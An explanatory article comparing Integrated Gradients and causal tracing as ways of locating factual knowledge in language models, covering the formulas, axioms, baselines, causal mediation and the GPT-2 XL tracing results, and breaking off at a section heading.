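# Integrated Gradients and causal tracing as ways of locating knowledge in language models

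## The question of where a language model holds a fact

A large language model can complete the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact into it directly. The model learned it during training, which adjusted a very large set of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models compute their outputs, use two families of methods to find which internal parts matter when a model recalls a fact. One family relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change. The best-known of these methods, Integrated Gradients (IG), dates from 2017 and averages gradients along a path from a reference value to the actual one. The other family relies on interventions. Causal tracing, the intervention most closely tied to factual recall, corrupts the model's information about the subject, restores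 one internal value, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

Integrated gradients (IG) and causal tracing do not always locate a fact in the same place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing and reported that IG was "very sensitive to local features" but did not show the "large-scale global logic" visible in their own maps, mainly a concentration of effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, have since recovered much the same map from gradients. They scored each layer by multiplying its activations by their gradients, and the resulting ranking of layers correlated with the causal tracing ranking at 0.90 in one model and 0.98 in another. Their score differs from IG because it uses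 the gradient at a single point instead of along a path, and their two models fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute IG's failure in the 2022 paper to gradients in general.

When the two methods disagree, many in the field would trust the intervention. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the common view that patching, the general name for overwriting internal values, tests a component's role more rigorously than scores like IG. That may well be right, but it depends on what one wants to know about the component, and "where the fact is" covers several different questions.

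### A transformer as a grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Space Needle is in downtown" becomes seven tokens, because "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates these vectors layer by layer. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight model on which Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments, has 48 layers, so this prompt produces 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states. The model computes its next word from only the hidden state at the last token after the last layer.

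Each layer contains two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions. The MLP module (for "multilayer perceptron", the feed-forward part of the layer) processes each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the contributions of the attention and MLP modules. The hidden state is therefore a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer of GPT-2 XL, the state at any position equals the original token vector plus 96 module outputs.

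Dividing the credit for "Seattle" among those 96 terms is difficult because every module computes its output from the sum so far, using nonlinear functions. A vector added at layer 10 changes what the modules in layers 11 to 48 add. Any method that assigns importance to one place in the grid has to handle these later effects, and much of the difference between IG and causal tracing comes from how they do it.

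In GPT-type models, attention lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the Space Needle prompt, the hidden state at "le" therefore contains nothing from "is in downtown" at any layer, so whatever it contributes to the answer must come from the name alone. This is part of why a large effect at the last subject token, the final token of the name the fact is about, is interesting. A "site" here means one place in the grid, specified by module type, layer and token position.

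### What counts as a fact

The literature on factual recall defines a fact narrowly, as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. In the running example, $s$ is the Space Needle, $r$ is the relation of being in the downtown of a city, and $o$ is Seattle. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the experimenter measures the probability that the model gives to the object as the next token. Knowing a fact is therefore a matter of degree. Meng and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts for which GPT-2 XL produced the correct object, and the average probability of the correct token was only 27.0%. The definition also leaves out much of what people call knowledge, such as how to carry out a procedure or why an event happened, and results about triples may not extend to these kinds of knowledge.

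Earlier work gives a rough account of how recall proceeds across the grid, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises in three stages. Attention modules in the early layers gather the pieces of the name into the last subject token. MLP modules then add attributes of the entity to the hidden state there. Later, attention carries the attribute that matches the relation to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. If the account is right, a map of importance for "Seattle" should show high importance at "le" in the early and middle layers and at "downtown" near the top.

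### Gradients and interventions

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input or internal value changes, for a change small enough that the rate stays constant. Bau Lab's teaching page *Week 7* gives made-up scores for the prompt "The cat sat on the mat", which the model continues with "because". The size of the gradient is 0.35 for "cat" and 0.02 for the opening "The", so moving the value for "cat" by 0.01 would shift the output by about 0.0035, while the same move for "The" would shift it by about 0.0002. In a real model, each token is a vector, with a separate gradient for every number in it. Gradients take little compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give them at every site at once.

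An intervention sets a value inside the model by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". On the intact prompt, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens lowered it to 0.001. The drop of 0.922 directly measures the effect of the noise, with no assumption about small changes. Interventions take a lot of computing time because each site needs its own run. Testing every hidden state for this seven-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 336 runs.

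An input's gradient can be zero even when a large change to that input would alter the output. Suppose a function's output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ doesn't affect the output, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called saturation, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a whole path largely to account for it.

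Interventions also have a weakness. Adding noise to a name's vectors produces an input that matches no text anyone could type, so the model's behaviour in that run may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The results of both Integrated Gradients and causal tracing depend on which change the researcher chooses to consider and how large it is.

### Three meanings of location

Most claims about where a language model holds a fact are about the hidden states that carry it during a run, the weights that store it between runs, or the neurons that respond to it. Papers easily switch from one of these to another.

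Hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, so locating a fact in them at the last subject token in the middle layers means that the information passes through there on its way to the answer. Hase and colleagues read causal tracing this way, as evidence about where the model carries factual information while processing a prompt. The information need not pass through just one layer. Hochman and colleagues took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and replaced the activations for the name, at chosen layers, with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without Merkel's name at those layers. In two models of about 8 billion weights, they found that most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and that for most facts at least one other set of layers would also work. An averaged map can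 accurately show one bright region and still hide this redundancy.

A model's weights remain when no prompt is running, so it is natural to say that facts are stored there. Meng and colleagues treated recall and storage separately. They used causal tracing to study recall, proposed that the MLP modules at the traced site store the association, and then tested that proposal by changing those modules' weights. Inferring storage from activations needs an extra step like this because, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching*, a module can look critical in the activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, while its own weights hold little of the capability. They transplanted weights, instead of activations, from a specialised model into its base model. The likely sources were in shallow layers, and the modules that collect and route the signal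 were in later ones. They studied instruction following, not factual recall, but the same reasoning applies. Restoring a state and getting "Seattle" back shows that the information was in that state, but doesn't show which weights put it there.

The neuron is a finer unit, a pair of weight vectors within an MLP module. One vector detects a pattern in the hidden state, and the module adds the other to the running sum in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across many prompts. For 99% of the 200 well-known entities they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12.3% of its normal level, while recall of facts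 about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with a placeholder, giving the placeholder the average vector of many entities, and switching on a single neuron linked to the missing name. On questions the model could answer when the name was present, a correct answer then appeared among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, against 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models. They interpret the neurons as points of access to an entity's identity, in which case the facts about Obama could be stored somewhere else.

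IG entered the study of factual recall at this level in 2022, when Dai and colleagues used it to identify what they called knowledge neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a replication on 20 prompts, in which an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to one group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Largely the same neurons scored highest whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter", which would be surprising if they stored particular facts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons route information and that IG "conflates influence with storage", but twenty prompts and one layer are a small basis for a general conclusion. The same criticism applies to causal tracing when its results are read as a map of storage, because it also measures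 influence.

### Why anyone wants a location

Researchers look for where a model holds a fact partly out of scientific curiosity about how a network trained to predict text comes to hold facts at all, and partly for practical reasons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that the opacity of language models limits how well people can debug and control them. It treats finding the responsible components as the step before changing anything.

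Someone auditing a model wants to know what it relied on in a particular case. Bau Lab gives the example of a translation system that must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" and "the nurse". Scores on the input words can show whether a stereotype drove the choice. Such an audit concerns a single run, so the relevant things to examine are the model's states during that run and the inputs that produced them.

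Editing is different because it requires changing the weights. Models learn some facts wrongly, and others go out of date. Park and Jo give the example that a model may still name Barcelona as Lionel Messi's club when it should be Inter Miami. Retraining the full model is expensive and can damage unrelated knowledge, so it would help to know which few weights to change. Causal tracing became popular partly because it seemed to identify them. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing results are almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited weights. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model.

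## What Integrated Gradients measures

Integrated Gradients takes the difference between a network's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline, and divides that difference among the network's inputs. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the researcher wants to explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for features such as the pixels of an image or the word vectors of a sentence. They justified the baseline by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. Later researchers applied the method to hidden states and neurons, where it is an alternative to causal tracing.

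### The formula

Let $F$ be the network, treated as a function that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one number, such as the probability of "Seattle". Let $x'$ be the baseline. The IG score of the $i$-th number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along a straight line from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. Halfway along, every number in the list is midway between its baseline value and its actual value. The integral is the average gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ over this line. Multiplying it by the difference $x_i - x'_i$ turns a rate of change into an amount of change in $F$. If $F$ is a probability, the scores are amounts of change in probability, which can be positive or negative.

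In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

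They show how the averaging deals with saturation using $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so that $f$ levels off at $x = 1$. Let the input be $x = 2$, where the gradient is zero, and the baseline 0. On the IG path the input is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½, and

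$$\mathrm{IG} = (2 - 0) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

Potts (2022) ran this example in a Stanford course notebook. The product of gradient and input was 0, and IG with 50 steps gave 1.

### Completeness and its proof

In that example the score equals $f(2) - f(0)$, the whole change in output. With many inputs, the scores add up to the whole change:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the path. Since $g$ depends on a single variable, the theorem gives

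$$F(x) - F(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all $i$ of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point. Integrating each term gives the IG score for that $i$.

A curved path would give the same total but could divide it differently among the inputs. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with $F = x_1 x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the rest of the unit square. The straight line gives each input ½. A path that curves below the diagonal gives $x_1$ less and $x_2$ more.

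Lerma and Lucas also corrected the conditions of the original proof, which were too weak for networks with sharp corners like those of ReLU. Their version requires the function's steepness to be bounded and its gradient to exist at almost every point of the path. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second condition when the path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where IG is undefined. An exact tie along a whole path is unlikely in a trained language model, so in practice completeness is mostly used to check the arithmetic. If the scores do not add up to the difference between the two outputs, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

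A commenter on *Interpretability*, a 2024 post in which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defends using IG inside networks, saw no need for completeness and no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. The reply in the discussion was that scores without some such limit hardly count as attributions. The product $x_1 x_2$ illustrates the disagreement. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the effects of the two removals add up to 2. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, and IG gives each input ½, which differs from the effect of removing either one. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a component is missing should therefore remove it and measure the change. Saying that a component accounts for a third of the output requires shares that add up, and therefore some convention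 for dividing joint effects.

### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms because they could find no experiment that would isolate a bad attribution method. If deleting the highlighted pixels changes the output in an unexpected way, the fault may lie with the highlighting, with the model, or with the unnatural image that the deletion produced. They started from properties that any attribution method should have:

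- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. Plain gradients fail this test when the function saturates.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their insides differ.
- Completeness, as above.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

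They also wanted any feature that the function ignores to score zero, and they wanted the scores to be linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of each network's scores.

Most of this comes from economics. Suppose $F$ is the cost of a shared project and $x_i$ is what participant $i$ demands from it. With a baseline of zero, IG charges each participant the marginal cost of their demand, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to full size. Aumann and Shapley published this rule in 1974.

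The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the rule about ignored features. It also claimed that IG is the only path method that respects symmetry. Both claims needed correction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the first relied on a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that a larger demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem therefore does not cover networks whose output can fall as an input grows. They restored the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy all these axioms are averages over paths on which no input reverses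 direction.

As for the second claim, Lerma and Lucas observed that symmetry restricts only features with matching values and baselines, so a method can use curved paths elsewhere. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) resolved this by also requiring that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

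Averages over several paths are still a serious alternative. The best known is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer a case that favours IG. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2, the Shapley value again splits the output evenly, while IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it. The axioms rule out many methods, but choosing IG from those that remain depends on a preference about how to divide joint effects.

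### From input features to hidden layers

In the formula, $x$ does not have to be the network's input. One can split the network at a layer and write $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations from the prompt and $G$ computes the output from those activations. IG then applies to $G$, with the activations $h = H(x)$ as the input and another set of activations $h'$ as the baseline. In GPT-2 XL each hidden state contains 1,600 numbers, so a seven-token prompt has 11,200 numbers at every layer. IG gives each number a score, and the score of a hidden state is the sum of its 1,600 scores.

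Apollo Research's post argues for IG here because the axes used to measure a hidden state are largely arbitrary, and a rotated set would describe the same vector equally well. If one axis points exactly along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit and the others none. IG with a baseline of zero behaves this way, and the post sketches a proof that no other path method does. The sketch starts from the 2017 uniqueness claim, so it needs the same extra axiom. The practical benefit for locating facts is that the total for a hidden state does not depend on the choice of axes.

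Completeness now applies to each layer separately. If the baselines for all layers come from one alternative run of the model, the scores of the hidden states in each layer add up to the output of the actual run minus that of the alternative run. Adding scores across layers would count this difference once per layer. MLP and attention modules are different because the running sum of the hidden state bypasses them. If the rest of that sum keeps its actual value, the scores for one module add up only to the effect of replacing that module's activations with their baseline.

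"IG on a neuron" can mean several things, depending on what moves along the path. In layer IG, all the activations in the layer move together in a straight line from $h'$ to $h$. In single-unit IG, one activation moves and the others in its layer stay at their actual values. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2021) defines its scores this way, moving one MLP neuron from 0 to its actual value. Because only one activation moves, completeness makes the score equal to the entire change in output that the move causes.

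Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed, keeps the straight line at the network's input. The hidden activations follow wherever the moving input takes them. The conductance of unit $j$ is the part of the input's IG scores that flows through that unit, and Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it simplifies to

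$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $h_j$ is the unit's activation when the network runs on $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The formula is a path method applied to the hidden layer along the curve that the activations trace, so it also satisfies completeness.

A small network shows how far the three can differ. Let the input be a single number $x$, the hidden units be $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and the output be $h_1 h_2$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

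| Method | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Single-unit IG | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Layer IG moves both units at the same pace and splits the output evenly between them. Under conductance, $h_2$ rises mostly late, when $h_1$ is already large and each increase in $h_2$ adds more to the output. Single-unit IG gives each unit the full output because the other unit is already at its final value.

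Conductance therefore reflects how both the earlier and later layers behave. A unit whose activation rises along the path and then returns to its starting value can have nonzero conductance, while its layer IG attribution with the same endpoints is exactly zero. Layer IG is better suited to measuring what a particular hidden state contributes once the model has computed it.

The early experiments did not show that integration improves much on a single gradient for hidden units. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed high-scoring filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image, one at a time from an image classifier. Over 100 images, the resulting drop in the classifier's score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the product of gradient and activation. They argued that the test favours the simpler measure because removing one filter at a time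 resembles taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's units together from a network that classifies handwritten digits, then compared the actual change in output with the sum of the removed units' scores. In the first layer they tested, the average error was about 458 for integrated gradients and 457 for the gradient times the distance from the baseline. They warned against generalising from this result, since a single gradient can still fail badly where the network saturates.

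### How the baseline changes the question

The baseline is the starting point of the path, so it determines how much each input feature changes along the path. A feature that already equals its baseline value does not change and scores zero, however much the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0 and the baseline were all zeros, IG would attribute none of the model's prediction of danger to blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal. Similarly, with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image score zero.

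Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. For images they used a black image, and for text they replaced each word's vector with zeros. No word has that vector, but they argued that training gives unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the natural choice for a word with no importance. There is no obvious reason for this argument about word vectors to hold for a hidden state in the middle of a network.

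The choice of baseline can greatly affect the result. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests IG on 500 images with three baselines and measures how well the scores pick out the pixels that drive the prediction. IG scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, also warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. Such heavy dependence on a setting that the researcher picks raises the question of whether the result describes the model at all.

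The usual reply is that every explanation compares the actual case with another, and that IG at least makes the comparison explicit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage for this reason, though it cautions against baselines such as an average state that the real system never enters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make. The reply works well when a researcher has a specific comparison in mind, but it does little to justify an attribution map that uses a zero baseline because that is the software's default.

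Suppose that a hidden state in the Space Needle prompt had just two parts. One, with a value of 4, records how clearly the state represents the building, and the other, with a value of 2, how clearly it represents the request for a location. Let the model's score for "Seattle" be their product, 8. Layer IG then gives these results:

| Baseline | Baseline values | Credit to building | Credit to request | Sum |
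|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean over varied questions about the same building | (4, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Run with a corrupted subject | (1, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three rows are correct. The zero baseline compares the state with an empty one. The mean baseline compares this question with other questions about the Space Needle, so the building itself gets no credit. The corrupted baseline compares a run in which the building is identifiable with one in which it isn't, and all the credit goes to the subject.

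Using mean activations as baselines causes a further problem inside a network. Apollo Research points out that the average activation at one layer is generally not what the network would compute from the average activation at the layer before. The baselines at different layers then do not belong to any single run, so the totals for different layers need not agree. Zero baselines can have the same problem. The post leaves the choice of baseline unsolved.

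A corrupted run avoids the mismatch because the model itself computes the baseline for every layer. It also means that only hidden states changed by the corruption can have nonzero scores. In a language model that processes text from left to right, hidden states before the subject's name are identical in both runs, so they score exactly zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves a similar result for medical images. If the baseline is a perfect healthy version of the same scan, IG assigns nonzero scores only to the diseased parts.

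If the corruption is random noise, each draw gives a different baseline, and a researcher can average the scores over many draws. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness then holds on average, meaning that the averaged scores add up to the output of the clean run minus the mean output of the corrupted runs.

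## What causal tracing measures

Causal tracing compares the same two runs as Integrated Gradients with a corrupted baseline, but it restores a clean hidden state in the corrupted run in a single step, without gradients or a path. The resulting increase in the answer's probability is an indirect effect, a concept from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine and social policy.

### Direct and indirect effects

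Suppose a drug causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Part of the drug's total effect on recovery therefore runs through aspirin, the mediator, and part does not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the two parts in a way that still works when causes interact. Let $Y$ be a patient's recovery, $x$ taking the drug and $x^*$ not taking it. Let $Z_x$ be the amount of aspirin the patient would take with the drug, and $Z_{x^*}$ the amount without it. Then:

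$$\text{total effect} = Y_x - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

The direct effect is how the outcome changes when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is how the outcome changes when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

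In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they don't necessarily. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though giving the patient the drug cures them. So a mediator with an indirect effect of zero may still matter in combination with something else. Indirect effects also lack IG's completeness.

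Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that indirect effects are easier to measure in language models than in people. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a model on two versions of a prompt, record every internal value, and copy any of them from one run to the other. Vig and colleagues studied neurons and attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 2.4% and 31.5%, raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had when the word was "man".

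In a related experiment on GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The heads also worked largely independently, as the effect of changing them all at once differed by at most 11.3% from the sum of their separate effects. Maps of importance are easy to read when effects add up like this, but the modules involved in factual recall interacted much more.

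### The three runs

Meng and colleagues adapted this approach to facts. The intact subject takes the place of the drug, and the hidden state at one site takes the place of aspirin. For each prompt, the procedure has three steps:

1. Clean run: run the model on the intact prompt and save every hidden state.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, then let the model run as usual.
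3. Restoration run: repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one chosen token $i$ and layer $l$, replace the hidden state with the saved clean one. The model computes everything after that point without further interference.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability in the restoration run. The total effect and the indirect effect of the site are

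$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The second formula is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the noised subject as $x^*$ and the intact subject as $x$. Repeating step 3 for every site maps the grid. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, measures a different quantity.

Suppose the researcher restores the state after layer 15 at "le", the last token of "The Space Needle". The states at "Space" and "Need" remain corrupted, and attention modules in later layers at "le" still read from them. "Seattle" becomes likely again only if the restored state contains enough information and the later layers can use it despite the corrupted states.

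If the three-stage account of recall is right, restoring the state at "le" should help most in the middle layers, after that state includes information from the rest of the name and before attention has carried corrupted information to the end of the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the state should help more in later layers, and restoring it at the final layer must recover the answer completely.

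### The map for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the model's token vectors and repeated each trace with ten different draws. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The strongest average indirect effects were as follows, with layers counted from 0:

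| What they restored | Token | Layers | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Around 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Strongest window | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | Around 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The map has two regions of strong effect. The late site, at the last prompt token in the upper layers, must exist because the model makes its prediction there. The early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers, was a new discovery, and Meng and colleagues did not see it in their IG maps. MLP modules account for most of the effect at the early site, while attention modules matter more at the late one.

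For each prompt, Meng and colleagues also found the run of ten MLP outputs whose restoration raised the probability most. These best runs raised it to 23.6% on average, close to the clean value, while the best fixed location for all prompts raised it to only 15.0%. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because the highest of several hundred noisy results will be high partly by chance. The rest suggests that the strongest location varies from fact to fact.

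Meng and colleagues also tested how the early site produces its effect. They restored a hidden state at a subject token as before, but forced the MLP modules at that token to give the same outputs as in the corrupted run, so the restored state could influence the answer only along routes that avoided those modules. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules in the same way produced no such change. This is good evidence that the middle MLP modules do something essential between the lower states and the answer, whereas the map alone shows only that useful information has reached a state.

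The frozen run combines a clean hidden state with MLP outputs computed for a noised subject, which would never happen in normal use. Some of the lost effect may come from this mismatch rather than from removing the MLP modules' normal computation.

### Ten layers at a time

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect, and inferred that the decisive information builds up over several layers. So they restored ten consecutive outputs together and plotted the result at one layer. The value at layer $l$ therefore reflects layers $l-4$ to $l+5$, and the MLP peak around layer 17 is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. Single hidden states need no window because each is a running sum that includes the outputs of all earlier modules at its position.

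Restoring modules in windows makes the location less precise. If one MLP module produced the whole effect, every window containing it would show the full effect, and the map would have a plateau ten layers wide. A broad peak could therefore come from one important layer, ten equally important ones, or anything in between. A single important layer is unlikely here, because restoring single modules had so little effect.

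Restoring a window of neighbouring layers together also gives a higher peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. The peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

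They suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together may keep corrupted information from entering between them, or that several layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone. A gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects can also arise from converting scores to probabilities. Suppose that restoring each of ten layers adds 1 to the model's score for "Seattle", that the score starts at −5, and that the probability follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, a gain of 1.1 points. The ten separate gains add up to about 11 points, but restoring all ten layers at once raises the probability to 99.3%. This happens even though each layer contributes equally to the score and none interacts with another before the final conversion to a probability.

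This arithmetic cannot explain the whole gap. Zhang and Nanda also measured the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Across both measures and several settings, restoring layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

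Later papers do not always mention the windows. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a method for making generated text more factual, cites causal tracing as having established that recall is localised in mid-layer MLP modules. Its method removes contiguous spans of MLP modules, which fits the evidence better than choosing a single layer would. The windowed maps support a claim about a broad band of layers acting together, and so does the test with frozen MLP modules, because it freezes many layers' modules at once.

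### How the corruption shapes the map

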